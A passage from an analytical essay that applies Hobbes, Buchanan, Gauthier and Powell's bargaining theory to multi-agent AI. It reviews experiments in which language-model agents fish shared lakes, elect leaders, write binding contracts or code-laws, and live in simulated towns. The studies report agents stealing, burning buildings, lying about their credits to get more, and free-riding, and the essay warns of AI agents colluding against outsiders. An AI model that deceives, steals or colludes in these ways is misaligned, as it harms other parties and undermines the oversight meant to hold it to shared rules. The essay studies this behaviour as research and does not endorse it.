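This pattern fits Hobbes's reply, but it doesn't prove that fear of exclusion made the self-interested agents cooperate. Asking a model to rate its own conduct after every round may be enough to make it behave better. Ren and colleagues removed self-ratings and ratings of others together, so we can't separate their effects. A version in which agents wrote ratings that nobody could see or use would help test whether writing them is enough. A group with no altruists would be a harder test of cooperation. All the agents also had the same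 payoffs, so none was strong enough to disregard the threat of exclusion.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) examined unequal agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*. In one of their two games, agents run by Gemini Pro bid for a resource over ten rounds and received shares in proportion to their bids (Tullock's formula with *r* = 1). Two agents that each valued the whole resource at 2 would bid 0.5 in the single-round equilibrium and net 0.5 each, but they would net 0.9 each if both bid 0.1. The agents lowered their bids, though the prompt had told them that this would benefit everyone and that they should punish exploitation. In larger groups, they came close to the best joint result when they could see one another's individual bids, but not when they saw only the total.

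Yao and colleagues found that agents who stood to gain very unequal amounts stopped matching one another's choices once doing so cost them too much profit. The study did not make agents unequal in their power to hurt one another, so this is only indirect evidence about how a stronger agent would behave.

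## The terms on which unequal agents accept common rules

A boycott restrains a strong agent only if it harms that agent. An agent with little to fear from the others will accept common rules only if it does at least as well under them as it could by force, and the weaker agents need a reason to accept the rules too. In the 1970s the economist James Buchanan worked out what such an agreement would look like, without assuming, as Hobbes did, that people are roughly equal.

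### Buchanan's contract

*Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), starts with two people who share an island. Each divides his effort among producing goods, guarding them and raiding the other's stores, until neither can gain by changing only his own behaviour. Buchanan calls the result the natural distribution, a term he took from Winston Bush. It can be very unequal, and it has to come before any agreement because people can't bargain until they know roughly what they would have without one.

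The first agreement is to disarm. Each person guards and raids less in exchange for the other doing the same, which leaves both more time to produce. They don't yet have to agree on who owns what. The next agreement is about property, and the obvious rule, familiar from John Locke, is that people keep what they produce.

Buchanan points out that some people would reject this rule because they live better by raiding than they could by their own work. The less productive producer in the earlier example was in this position. Buchanan's solution is to make a transfer to such people before the rule takes effect, like the 67 that this agent needed before it would accept peace. Someone who expects to earn little may also agree without a transfer if the constitution funds public services through progressive taxes. On this account, the poor have a claim on the rich because redistribution was one of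 the terms on which the poor accepted the constitution.

The same reasoning applies when one side is much stronger. The strong might kill the weak, or let them work and seize what they make. The weak could then agree to work for the strong in return for a little more than bare subsistence. Both sides gain from this agreement because both spend less on fighting. Buchanan compares it to a slave contract and includes it to make his theory fully general.

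### The participation condition

An agreed institution can replace fighting only if every agent or coalition able to wreck it gets at least its fighting value from it. We can call this the participation condition. Let *W* be what the agents produce in peace, *K* the cost of running the institution, and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on the fighting values of the agents that could wreck it. Their shares can't add up to more than *W* − *K*, so the condition requires

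*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *K* ≤ *W*.

In the earlier bargaining example, A's fighting value was 45 and B's was 25, with 100 to share in peace. Matching both fighting values takes 70, which leaves at most 30 for running the institution and for gains. If running it takes 10, the agents could split the remaining 20 equally, so that A gets 55 and B gets 35. If running it takes 35, only 65 is left to share, so at least one agent would do better by fighting.

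These terms reflect the agents' relative power. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the value of fighting becomes 65 for A and 5 for B, and an equal split of the same gain gives A 75 and B 15. The institution is as efficient as before, but B's share has fallen by more than half.

Coalitions make the condition harder to meet. Suppose three equal agents share 100, and any two of them could get 60 by fighting the third. Each pair must then receive at least 60. Since every agent belongs to two of the three pairs, the three shares must add up to at least 90, which leaves at most 10 for running the institution. If a pair could get 70 by fighting, the shares would have to add up to at least 105, and no division could satisfy everyone even if running the institution used up none of the 100. A pair whose members expect to fall out after winning expects to gain less from fighting, so distrust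 among potential conquerors can help an institution survive.

An agent too weak to threaten anyone doesn't appear in the inequality. Suppose C could never win a fight but would produce 12 under the common rules, and the others would use 4 to protect it. They gain by including C only if it keeps less than 8. If C could get 3 by hiding, its share will fall between 3 and 8. If it could produce only 2, the others would leave it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes the same limit in moral theories based on mutual advantage. In these theories, a party must be able to contribute something or at least destabilise the agreement, a requirement that could exclude severely disabled people, the global poor and animals. Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum, among others, find this unacceptable.

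### Whether such a bargain is fair

In the example, A gets more than B because A is more likely to win a fight, which does not obviously justify the larger share. The philosopher John Rawls described the principle behind such bargains as "to each according to his threat advantage" and did not regard it as a principle of justice.

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, rejected Buchanan's starting point for a similar reason. He argued that a bargain should begin from what each party would have if nobody had gained by making others worse off. He called this the proviso, and derived it from Robert Nozick's reading of Locke. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, quotes Gauthier's reason, that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". The parties then divide the gains from cooperation so that the largest concession anyone makes, relative to what that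 party could have hoped for, is as small as possible. When the gain is something like money, this means splitting it equally.

The two starting points can produce very different results. In the earlier example, the more productive agent ends up with 83 under anarchy and the raider with 167, while in peace they could produce 400 and 100. If they start from anarchy and split the gain of 250 equally, they get 208 and 292. Under Gauthier's proviso, the raider can't count what it would have stolen, so they start from 400 and 100 and have no gain to divide unless they can also benefit from trading or working together.

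The second division looks fairer, but the raider has no reason to accept 100 when it can take 167. Gauthier replies that people have little reason to keep an agreement that rests on coercion once the threat has gone. This weakens Buchanan's bargain, because the raider must stay armed to keep collecting its 292, and the arms use up part of the gain. But this weakness doesn't give the raider a reason to disarm first.

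Hardin (2009), in *Bargaining for Justice*, calls Gauthier's theory partial because it covers only the surplus people create by working together, not what they could have produced alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more general problem for contract theorists. If they need moral rules to make the starting point fair, it is unclear what the agreement adds, but without such rules the outcome may simply reflect threats.

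Michael Moehler defends a compromise in *Minimal Morality* (2018), a theory for people who share few moral beliefs but want to live in peace. They first guarantee one another enough to live on, if there is enough for everyone, and above that level they accept terms that reflect bargaining power. If B needed 40 to survive in the first example, its share would rise from 35 to 40 and A's would fall to 50, which is still more than A could get by fighting. The guarantee is in A's interest because a neighbour who can't survive under the rules has no reason to keep them. However, A has less reason to offer it to a neighbour who could cause less trouble. Moehler relies on people's ordinary moral beliefs to protect those who could cause none, and artificial agents may not have such beliefs.

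### When power is about to shift

A bargain that satisfies everyone now can fail if they expect the balance of power to shift. Suppose two agents, A and B, both know that A's chance of winning a fight will soon fall from 0.6 to 0.2. The prize is worth 100, and each agent loses 15 by fighting. A can expect 45 from fighting now. After the shift, B could expect 80 − 15 = 65 from fighting, so A would get at most 35. Both would do better than by fighting now if B promised A 50 and kept the promise, but B would have no reason to keep it once it was stronger. A therefore attacks now, even if it only wants to avoid the later loss. This is called preventive war, and it can happen even when neither side has secrets or misjudges the other.

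B might try to buy A off in the meantime. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, examines this possibility with a prize that renews itself every period. Suppose a fight settles the matter for good and does lasting damage, so that fighting now is worth 45 per period to A. The most B can offer before the shift is the whole prize, 100, for one period. After that, A gets at most 35. With a discount factor of *δ*, A prefers to fight if

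45/(1 − *δ*) > 100 + 35*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 45 > 100 − 65*δ*, so A fights if *δ* is above about 0.85. When *δ* is 0.8, fighting is worth 225 and peace is worth at most 240. When *δ* is 0.9, fighting is worth 450 and peace at most 415. Patience makes fighting more attractive, as it did in the earlier case of a victory that lasts for good. In this case, the reason is that a more patient A cares more about the long period in which it will be weak.

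Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the whole prize minus what the two sides could secure by force. For very patient agents in the example, B's fighting value per period rises by 40, from 25 to 65, while the surplus is only 30. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, B's fighting value would rise by 20. A could still get up to 55 after the shift, so it would not need to attack.

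Powell shows that a struggle inside one of the parties can have the same effect. Suppose the faction leading a coalition keeps 90% of its income, while a faction out of power gets 10%. The leaders have a 50% chance of staying in power if they make peace, and a 90% chance if they win a war. War destroys a fifth of a prize worth 100, and their side has a 60% chance of winning. If they fight, the leaders can expect about 39 for themselves. If they make peace, they can expect half of whatever their coalition receives, so they will accept a deal only if it gives the coalition at least 79. The other side would rather fight than concede more than 68. Deals that would benefit both coalitions therefore fail, because the leaders who must agree to them are less likely to stay in power after making peace than after winning a war.

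Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts between states exceedingly rare. But an artificial agent's strength can grow faster than a national economy, since its developer can replace it with a better version or give it more processors.

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the same problem to politics in general in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), arguing that nobody can enforce a bargain against whoever holds power. The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their bargains will reach an efficient arrangement, whoever starts with the rights. If it applied to politics, a ruler would never keep a wasteful institution, because his subjects could pay him to replace it. But if the subjects pay first, the ruler can keep both the money and the old institution, and if he gives up power first, they can stop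 paying.

### Ways to make the promise hold

One remedy is to constrain the agent that will become stronger. In the example, A has no reason to attack if it can count on 45 in every period, which would leave B with 55. But B could later get 65 by fighting. Any arrangement that lowers B's payoff from a later attack by at least 10 per period removes its incentive to fight. The constraint has to offset only this difference, so it can be much smaller than B's total power.

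Some experimental evidence supports commitments that bind only one side. In a laboratory test, *The Political Coase Theorem* found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit, even when some could commit more than others and when they had to redistribute political power to take advantage of the opportunity.

Agents can also look for an outside guarantor. Buchanan compares the state to a referee two boys appoint before a game of marbles, because each knows that the other will be tempted to cheat. Two players might manage without a referee, since each can respond to cheating by ending the game. In a large group, one player's cheating hardly affects what the others do, so everyone has a reason to cheat and the group needs an enforcer. But Buchanan sees no obvious way to restrain the enforcer, who must be able to use force against the players.

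A guarantor strong enough to punish A and B is usually strong enough to wreck the institution, so the participation condition must also count the guarantor's own fighting value. If it could seize 35 for itself while the others' fighting values stayed at 45 and 25, the total would be 105, and the 100 available would not be enough to satisfy all three. A good guarantor can therefore hurt whoever breaks the agreement but would gain little by taking the prize.

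Slowing the shift gives the declining agent more time to be compensated. At a discount factor of 0.9, A attacked because getting the whole prize for one period was not enough compensation. If the shift took one period longer, A could have the whole prize for two periods. Peace would then be worth up to 100 + 90 + 283.5 = 473.5 to A, more than the 450 from fighting. B would also accept this, since it would get 65 in every later period.

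Transfers can shift power, for example when one side gives up land that the other could use as a base. Fearon found that such concessions need not lead to endless further demands and then war. As Powell explains, if each small concession changes the odds of victory only slightly, the rising side can keep demanding the most the other would give up rather than fight. This process can break down when one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fifth of the prize, the chance of winning has to jump by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain.

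A strong agent may also give up part of its share. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the next chapter of his book, Buchanan imagines that A and B would get 10 and 2 under anarchy, and agree on terms that give them 15 and 7. Years later, A comes to believe that each would now get 6 under anarchy. B would then have little to lose by breaking the agreement, which gives it only 1 more than anarchy would. A may therefore offer to change the division to 13 and 9 to make the agreement more secure. In a larger group, A would worry that the enforcer might become reluctant to defend terms so far from people's actual strength. Buchanan suspected that some heirs to great fortunes who campaign for justice are making this calculation, perhaps without realising it.

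The example also passes Powell's test, if we treat each agent's anarchy payoff as what it could secure by force. B's payoff rises by 4, which is less than the surplus of 10 from the original agreement, so A had no reason to attack before its strength declined. With a smaller surplus or a larger shift, A might have started a preventive war instead of offering new terms.

### Signals of restraint

An agent that is about to become dominant may want to convince the others that it won't abuse its position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could do this if it seemed likely to develop very powerful AI before its rivals. They are concerned about a decisive strategic advantage, which would let a country get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They think AI may not provide one, but a rival that feared for its survival might still attack to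 prevent it.

In Patell and Guest's basic game, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A first chooses how costly a signal to send. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If B doesn't attack, A obtains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If A exploits it, an aggressive A gains *V*, a restrained A gains nothing, and B loses more than *c*. Patell and Guest solve four versions of the game, each with a different kind of signal.

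| Signal | When A pays | Can it secure peace? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it exploits its advantage | Yes, if the cost is at least *V* |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the payment if it shows restraint | Yes, if the cost is at least *V* |

Suppose *V* is 50 and *c* is 20. An aggressive state would accept a sunk cost of up to 70 to avoid a preventive war, because it would escape a loss of 20 and later gain 50. A restrained state would accept only up to 20, because it gains only the avoidance of war. An aggressive state will therefore copy any signal that a restrained state is willing to send. Accepting the cost doesn't change what either state would do with the advantage, so B learns nothing useful. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

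A can instead tie its hands by accepting a penalty if it exploits its advantage. If the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive A prefers restraint. Both types then send the signal, and B can hold back without knowing which type it faces. The signal can reveal A's type only if the penalty is at least 70 and an aggressive A considers an unused advantage at least as bad as preventive war, perhaps because a rival might catch up. An aggressive A then refuses to send the signal, and B attacks it.

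Domination could be worth so much that no feasible penalty would make a promise to forgo it credible. Leaders commonly commit themselves by making promises in public, but American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country would have less reason to care what other countries thought.

Patell and Guest also worry that a restrained government may become aggressive, either because its leaders change or because power tempts them. They calculate that B should hold back only if the chance of this is at most *c* divided by B's loss from domination. If that loss is 100, the limit is 20%. Their calculation seems to overstate the problem for tied hands, because in their game a large enough cost restrains both types. A change of government would matter only if the new leaders valued domination so much that the cost no longer deterred them.

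They suggest several ways to create a larger cost. The United States could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the country kept its commitment. It could, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them after an attack. This avoids setting a return date, after which the United States would be free to attack. But the chips might be worth little to a country that AI had made enormously rich, and such a country might be able to take them back by force.

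Two other proposals depend on machinery. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression, and "automatic degradation" would lock or destroy some of a country's own military or financial systems if it struck first. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. For weapons, the main difficulty is building a sensor that neither side can fool. A rule that disables a missile over a certain territory would be easier to check, because it depends only on the missile's location, not on who started the war. Rivals would also need evidence that the country had no secret weapons that lacked these limits.

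Signals of restraint can help even if they are too weak to guarantee it, because the rival is also unsure whether the sender will ever gain a decisive advantage. Suppose B sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would then get it, and an 80% chance that A would use it to dominate B. B's risk of domination is 24%. If B would lose 100 by being dominated, its expected loss is 24, so a preventive war in which it would lose 20 looks worthwhile. If a signal lowers the chance that A would use the advantage to 50%, B's expected loss falls to 15, and B does better to wait.

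## Language-model agents that make and enforce their own rules

Even if there are terms that every agent would accept, someone still has to write the rules, get them adopted and apply them. Since 2024, when Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim (the Governance of the Commons Simulation), researchers have tested whether language models can do this. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each agent privately decides how much to catch, and then they talk. The fish they leave double before the next round, up to the 100-ton limit, much like the money in Borah's shared pool.

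If the lake starts full, the agents can each take 10 tons indefinitely, though any one of them would gain in the short term by taking more. Most models of the time emptied the lake, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. The agents could promise to limit their catch, but they had no way to enforce those promises.

### Sanctions and elected leaders

Two studies from 2025 added sanctions. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, let agents choose repeatedly between a group whose members could punish or reward one another and a group without sanctions. Some ordinary models kept contributing to a common fund, while reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, tended to free-ride. Hugo Dante's *From Swords to Syntax*, whose title recalls Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are only words, compared commons with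 and without sanctions.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds leaders to the GovSim fishery. In the main version, eight agents fish for up to six rounds. Before each round, four candidates each propose a policy, and the other four agents elect one of the candidates. The candidates' prompts give them different characters, from altruists, who put the group's catch above their own, to competitors, who want to outdo everyone else. The winner opens the discussion and reports on the harvest, using figures that only it can see, but no agent has to follow its policy.

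The table shows the results for GPT-4o when the prompt told agents to be honest.

| Leader | Group's total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 |
| Fixed, competitive | 101 | 1.1 |

Across all the models and settings, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more than groups without leaders. They also caught 16.7% more than groups with fixed leaders, but the fixed-leader average includes groups whose leader was competitive. Groups with a permanent prosocial leader did better than groups with elected leaders. Elections therefore help mostly by protecting groups from a bad leader, and how much they help depends on the candidates. When GPT-4o agents were allowed to deceive and only one of the four candidates was prosocial, the groups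 lasted 1.8 rounds on average, about as long as groups with no leader.

Some of the gain over leaderless groups may come from the agents' prompts rather than from leadership. The groups that held elections included candidates with altruistic or prosocial prompts, who fished sparingly whether or not they won, while the leaderless groups consisted entirely of neutral agents. A fairer comparison would use the same eight characters without an election. Faulkner and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation, *Port of Mars*, in which less altruistic leaders kept their group alive more effectively, perhaps because they were better at coercing others to contribute.

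### Contracts that the game enforces

Faulkner's leaders could only persuade, but in *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents write agreements that took effect automatically. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off, and told each agent to maximise its own points. Without any help cooperating, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always made the selfish choice.

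In the contract version, each agent proposes payments that depend on what the players do. The agents vote on the proposals, and the winning proposal takes effect if everyone accepts it. In the prisoner's dilemma used in the study, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Suppose they agree that anyone who defects pays the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so cooperation is the better choice whatever the other player does.

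Agents could also let a mediator decide for them. The mediator was a program with a published plan, such as cooperating on behalf of its clients if everyone had signed up and defecting for them otherwise. In the remaining versions, agents played repeatedly, either with the same partner or with a new partner each round whose record they could see. In the table, 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

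| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single game, no help | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with their records and their past partners' records | 0.23 |
| Changing partners, with their own records only | 0.32 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Scores rose to at least 0.99 with contracts, mediators or a repeated partner. In the single game, what little cooperation there was disappeared, and scores fell to 0.02. Competition between models therefore encouraged cooperation only when the rules rewarded it.

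Reputation did much worse here than in Ren and colleagues' experiment. Half of Ren's agents were altruists, and all of them could drop a partner with a bad record. Tewolde's agents had to play whomever they met, so they could not boycott a cheat the way Vanderschraaf's agents do.

The contract results show that models can agree on good terms when an honest enforcer is available at no cost. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. But the game made the payments automatically, so nobody had to collect from an agent that refused to pay.

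### Laws written as code

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) gave agents a much wider choice of rules. Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that can't cover this from its catch or savings leaves the game for good. After each harvest, any agent can propose a law written as a short Python program. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move resources between agents and a common treasury, or exile an agent. Software tests each proposal and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

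Rehm ran eight models on three versions of the lake. Each version had 40 runs with laws and 40 without. Together, the agents need 35 units a round. The first lake can supply 50. The second declines to 32.5, but careful use of the early surplus is just enough to make up the difference. The third declines to 28, which is enough for four agents.

On the first lake, 52.5% of groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 75% of groups with laws. On the second lake the share was 5% with or without laws, and on the third it was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Even the difference on the first lake was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

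The third lake fails a test much like the participation condition, because 28 units are not enough to give five agents 7 each. Without other resources, the group has to exile someone or let someone starve. If each agent's vote counts as its power, Acemoglu and colleagues' theory of coalitions also predicts that four of five equal agents will expel the fifth. The four can then stay together, because any three who expelled the fourth would then split two against one.

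Rehm's agents often proposed exile but hardly ever approved it. Laws whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of proposals across the three lakes, and only 1.6% of these laws passed. On the third lake, 91 of the 118 such laws would have removed two or more agents at once, when removing one was enough. Agents voted for their own removal 6% of the time. Those who would have stayed voted in favour only 18% of the time, although they stood to gain. According to the coalition theory, they had one reason to refuse, since removing two agents would leave an unstable group of three.

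The wording of the ballot seems to have mattered more than such calculations. Rehm took one exile law from an earlier run and put it to new voters, changing only when it would take effect. The law won 8% of the vote when the preview named the agent to be removed immediately, and 55% when the removal would come in a later round and the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full code did not close this gap, and most voters in the delayed version mentioned the removal in their explanations.

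Adding a single sentence to the prompt also changed the votes. On the scarcest lake, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A reminder of their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a reminder to look after themselves cut it to 2.5%. Hobbes treats self-preservation as fixed in the parties to a covenant, but in these models it appeared to depend largely on how the prompt was written.

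Rehm tried three changes on the third lake. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised the share of groups that survived without starvation from 2.5% to 15%, though this could be chance. Extended reasoning raised it to 27.5%, as did a treasury stocked with 100 units. All eleven groups that succeeded through reasoning did so by removing members, whereas ten of the eleven that succeeded with a treasury kept all five. The reasoning result complicates the earlier finding that reasoning models free-ride, since here reasoning helped agents pass laws that benefited the group.

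The dictator's result shows that removing the need for agreement was not enough. It doesn't show that concentrated power is useless, because dictators enacted only 3.3 laws per run, compared with 10.6 for the reasoning groups. All seven groups that first exiled someone in the opening three rounds survived without starvation, compared with one in six of those that waited until round 6 or later. But as Rehm notes, groups healthy enough to act early may have been likely to survive anyway.

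### Five towns in Emergence World

In the fisheries, agents can attack one another only by overfishing or voting. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), from the company Emergence AI, describes simulated towns where agents can also punch, steal and burn down buildings. The team ran five towns of ten agents each for up to 15 days. A different model ran all the agents in each of four towns, and the fifth town had a mixture of the four models. The agents had more than 120 tools, long-term memories and access to live news.

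Agents needed energy, which they bought with credits that their peers awarded by vote. They died if their energy ran out or if the town voted to remove them. All five towns started with the same short constitution and a town hall where agents could propose laws, sanctions or changes to the constitution. Proposals needed the support of 70% of the agents, so any four of the ten could block one. A separate program carried out whatever passed.

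The crime totals for the four single-model towns come from Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026), and the other figures in the table come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Town | Crimes | Alive at the end | Self-government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour; 32 new articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Moderate voting; 12 new articles |
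| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after four days | Few proposals; no new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, after seven days | Proposals but no votes |
| Mixed | 237 | 3 | Most votes of all, with approval near 55%; 15 new articles |

The Gemini agents committed by far the most crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents hardly harmed one another but died because they neglected their own upkeep. Hobbes expected the absence of violence to free people to work, but peace alone did not lead the GPT-5-mini agents to do the work they needed to survive.

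The Claude town's agents committed no crimes even at the start, so its many laws may not explain its peace. Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether the agents obeyed the articles they added, and they class approval rates above 85% as rubber-stamping. The Claude town also had the most confirmed cases of dishonest begging for credits. A check of the credit records found 18 in which an agent claimed to have none while it still had some.

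The designers supplied the laws, the voting system and the means of carrying out decisions, so the agents never had to create a government. The prompts also gave the agents some reason to fight. They defined violence as a crime, but listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to gain influence, one of four needs that agents had to keep up. The need for influence resembles glory, Hobbes's third cause of quarrel. One agent's role was to "manufacture productive conflict". Every town had the same prompts, so the prompts can't explain the differences between towns, but they may have raised crime overall.

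Agents sometimes offered to trade something for a vote but seldom completed the trade. In the Grok town, they made about 25 such offers. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades, and in one of them the recipient later returned the money. They found no completed bribes. An unexpected benefit of the commitment problem may be that agents who can't enforce a bargain can't reliably corrupt one another.

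In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. One of the two Claude agents, Kade, committed three, and the other committed none. One of those Gemini agents had burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade threatened it once and stole from it twice. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in their own town.

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the other agents around it. The change in Grok's behaviour is large enough to be interesting, but the other agents were not the only difference between the towns. The three Grok agents in the mixed town had only three of the ten roles in the all-Grok town, which lasted just four days. Three offences by one Claude agent are very weak evidence of a general change. They look more like retaliation than growing lawlessness, and retaliation deters attacks in a repeated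 game.

The figures for each town come from a single run. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say the broad outcomes were similar, but they do not report how much the numbers varied. They used the companies' cheaper models and warn against treating the results as a ranking.

### When the stronger agents can choose too

The agents in Emergence World began with the same resources, but Richards, Cowser and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents*, studied a game in which agents start out unequal. Their 20 agents are simpler programs fitted to how people play the game, not language models. In each round, an agent divides its tokens between keeping them, giving them to others and attacking others. Giving makes the recipient richer, and attacking steals wealth. A rich agent's tokens have more effect.

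Richards and colleagues first searched for the best government for each kind of society. When all the agents were equally rich, a government designed to benefit its citizens needed to hold at most 3% of the society's wealth. When four of the 20 agents were programmed to gang up on the weak, it needed to hold 27% to 31%. The value of a government depended on how many such agents it had to restrain, as the conflict models would suggest.

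Next, unequal agents chose whether to support an institution with fees and, if so, which one. Both institutions followed fixed scripts for collecting fees, punishing attacks and handing out benefits. One rewarded merit, which tended to reduce inequality, and the other gave members benefits in proportion to the fees they had paid.

| Agents | Merit | Proportional | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 70% | 22% | 8% |
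| Middle | 2% | 42% | 56% |
| Rich | 2% | 56% | 43% |
| All | 39% | 35% | 26% |

The merit institution had more supporters, but the proportional one held almost four times as much wealth and usually won when the two fought. Even so, the poor did far better with these two institutions than with none, partly because they were attacked less by the rich and could find more trading partners. Inequality still grew, but more slowly than without institutions.

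In another version, one institution attacked anyone who did not belong to it. It attracted 87% of the agents, and only 5% stayed independent. Its size is poor evidence that agents liked it, because its attacks made staying outside dangerous. The dissenters in Hobbes's founding assembly face a similar choice. Once nearly everyone had joined, the institution had few outsiders left to rob, and the society became richer than under any other pair of institutions tested. Richards and colleagues compare this to armed groups in Congo that turned into governments.

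The good outcome depends on the script, which prevented the institution from turning on its own members. The institution also failed to become strong if another was already powerful enough to protect its victims. A predatory institution may therefore end up providing order if it arrives before such a rival.

### Imposed, chosen and invented rules

Even when agents have no say in the rules, changing them can change results. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, gave four buyers and four sellers the same preferences under five sets of market rules. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central market collected and matched sealed bids, but only 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs.

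The best rules also vary with the model. In *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026) modelled teams of agents on seven historical governments. Teams using MiniMax M2.5 did best under a design based on China's Tang dynasty, in which one office could send plans back for revision, and completed 88% of tasks. The same design was the worst of the seven for Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose teams completed 27%. The agents shared a goal, so the experiment concerns organisation rather than conflict.

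| Experiment | Where the rules came from | Differences in power |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | Imposed | No use of force |
| Fei and colleagues | Imposed | Some roles could overrule others |
| Faulkner and colleagues | Agents chose among candidates | Leaders had more information |
| Richards and colleagues | Agents chose from a menu | Large, and agents could attack |
| Tewolde and colleagues, contracts | Agents wrote terms in a fixed format | No use of force |
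| Rehm | Agents wrote laws under a fixed procedure | One vote each |
| Akkil and colleagues | Agents amended a supplied constitution | Equal at first, and agents could attack |

None of these experiments had unequal language-model agents invent a way of making and enforcing rules. The agents with the most freedom to write rules had equal votes, and the only agents that started with large differences in power chose between ready-made institutions. *Artificial Leviathan* came closer in that its agents began without a government, but the experiment's rules gave them few ways to form one except by submitting to a ruler.

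### The case for designing institutions

Some researchers conclude that making each model safe is not enough. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* (Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues) argues that agents with good individual aims can still produce unsafe results when they share limited resources. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes seven design principles, including accountable authority and ways to criticise and correct decisions. It also calls for experiments that put matched populations of agents under different institutions. *Institutional AI* (2026) and *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) also treat multi-agent safety as a matter of governance.

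*CoopEval* gives this position its best support. The same models, with the same selfish instructions, captured 80% of the available gain when they could make binding contracts, up from 7% when they could not. Changing the models' values could also have achieved this, but only if every developer or user cooperated, whereas contracts work even between selfish agents.

The main objection, made in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough: Prosocial Agents for Cooperative AI*, is that rules can't anticipate every situation, so agents also need some concern for others to handle the cases the rules miss. Rehm cites formal results to this effect. Emergence World supports the objection, since the number of crimes under the same laws and voting system ranged from 0 to 683 depending on the model. The fishery also shows that a good procedure is little help if the agents vote down the laws that would save them.

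These arguments leave room for both approaches, and most advocates of institutional design don't propose to stop aligning models. Deciding who enforces the rules is harder. Akkil and colleagues recommend software that blocks forbidden actions whatever an agent decides. In their own towns, agents could steal only because the designers had given them a tool for it. Such a barrier could do much of what Hobbes wanted a sovereign to do. However, whoever controls the software could still use it to serve their own interests, and it won't restrain agents that can get around it.

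Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms that help agents cooperate could also help them collude at the expense of outsiders. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people should have a say in the values built into these institutions for as long as they bear the consequences of what AI systems do. This may be hard to secure because, in Hadfield and Weingast's model, a self-enforcing order needs to protect only those whose help it needs to punish wrongdoers.

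## What copying, merging and large gaps in capability change

The agents in these experiments could bargain, vote and steal, but they couldn't copy themselves, read one another's code or combine into a single agent. Software can in principle do all three. Developers can also back it up and improve it quickly. Each of these features affects a different step of Hobbes's argument.

| Feature | Step in Hobbes's argument | What could change |
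|---|---|---|
| Copying | The weak can combine against the strong | One agent can become a coalition |
| Backups | Fear of death inclines people to peace | Losing a fight or suffering a punishment matters less |
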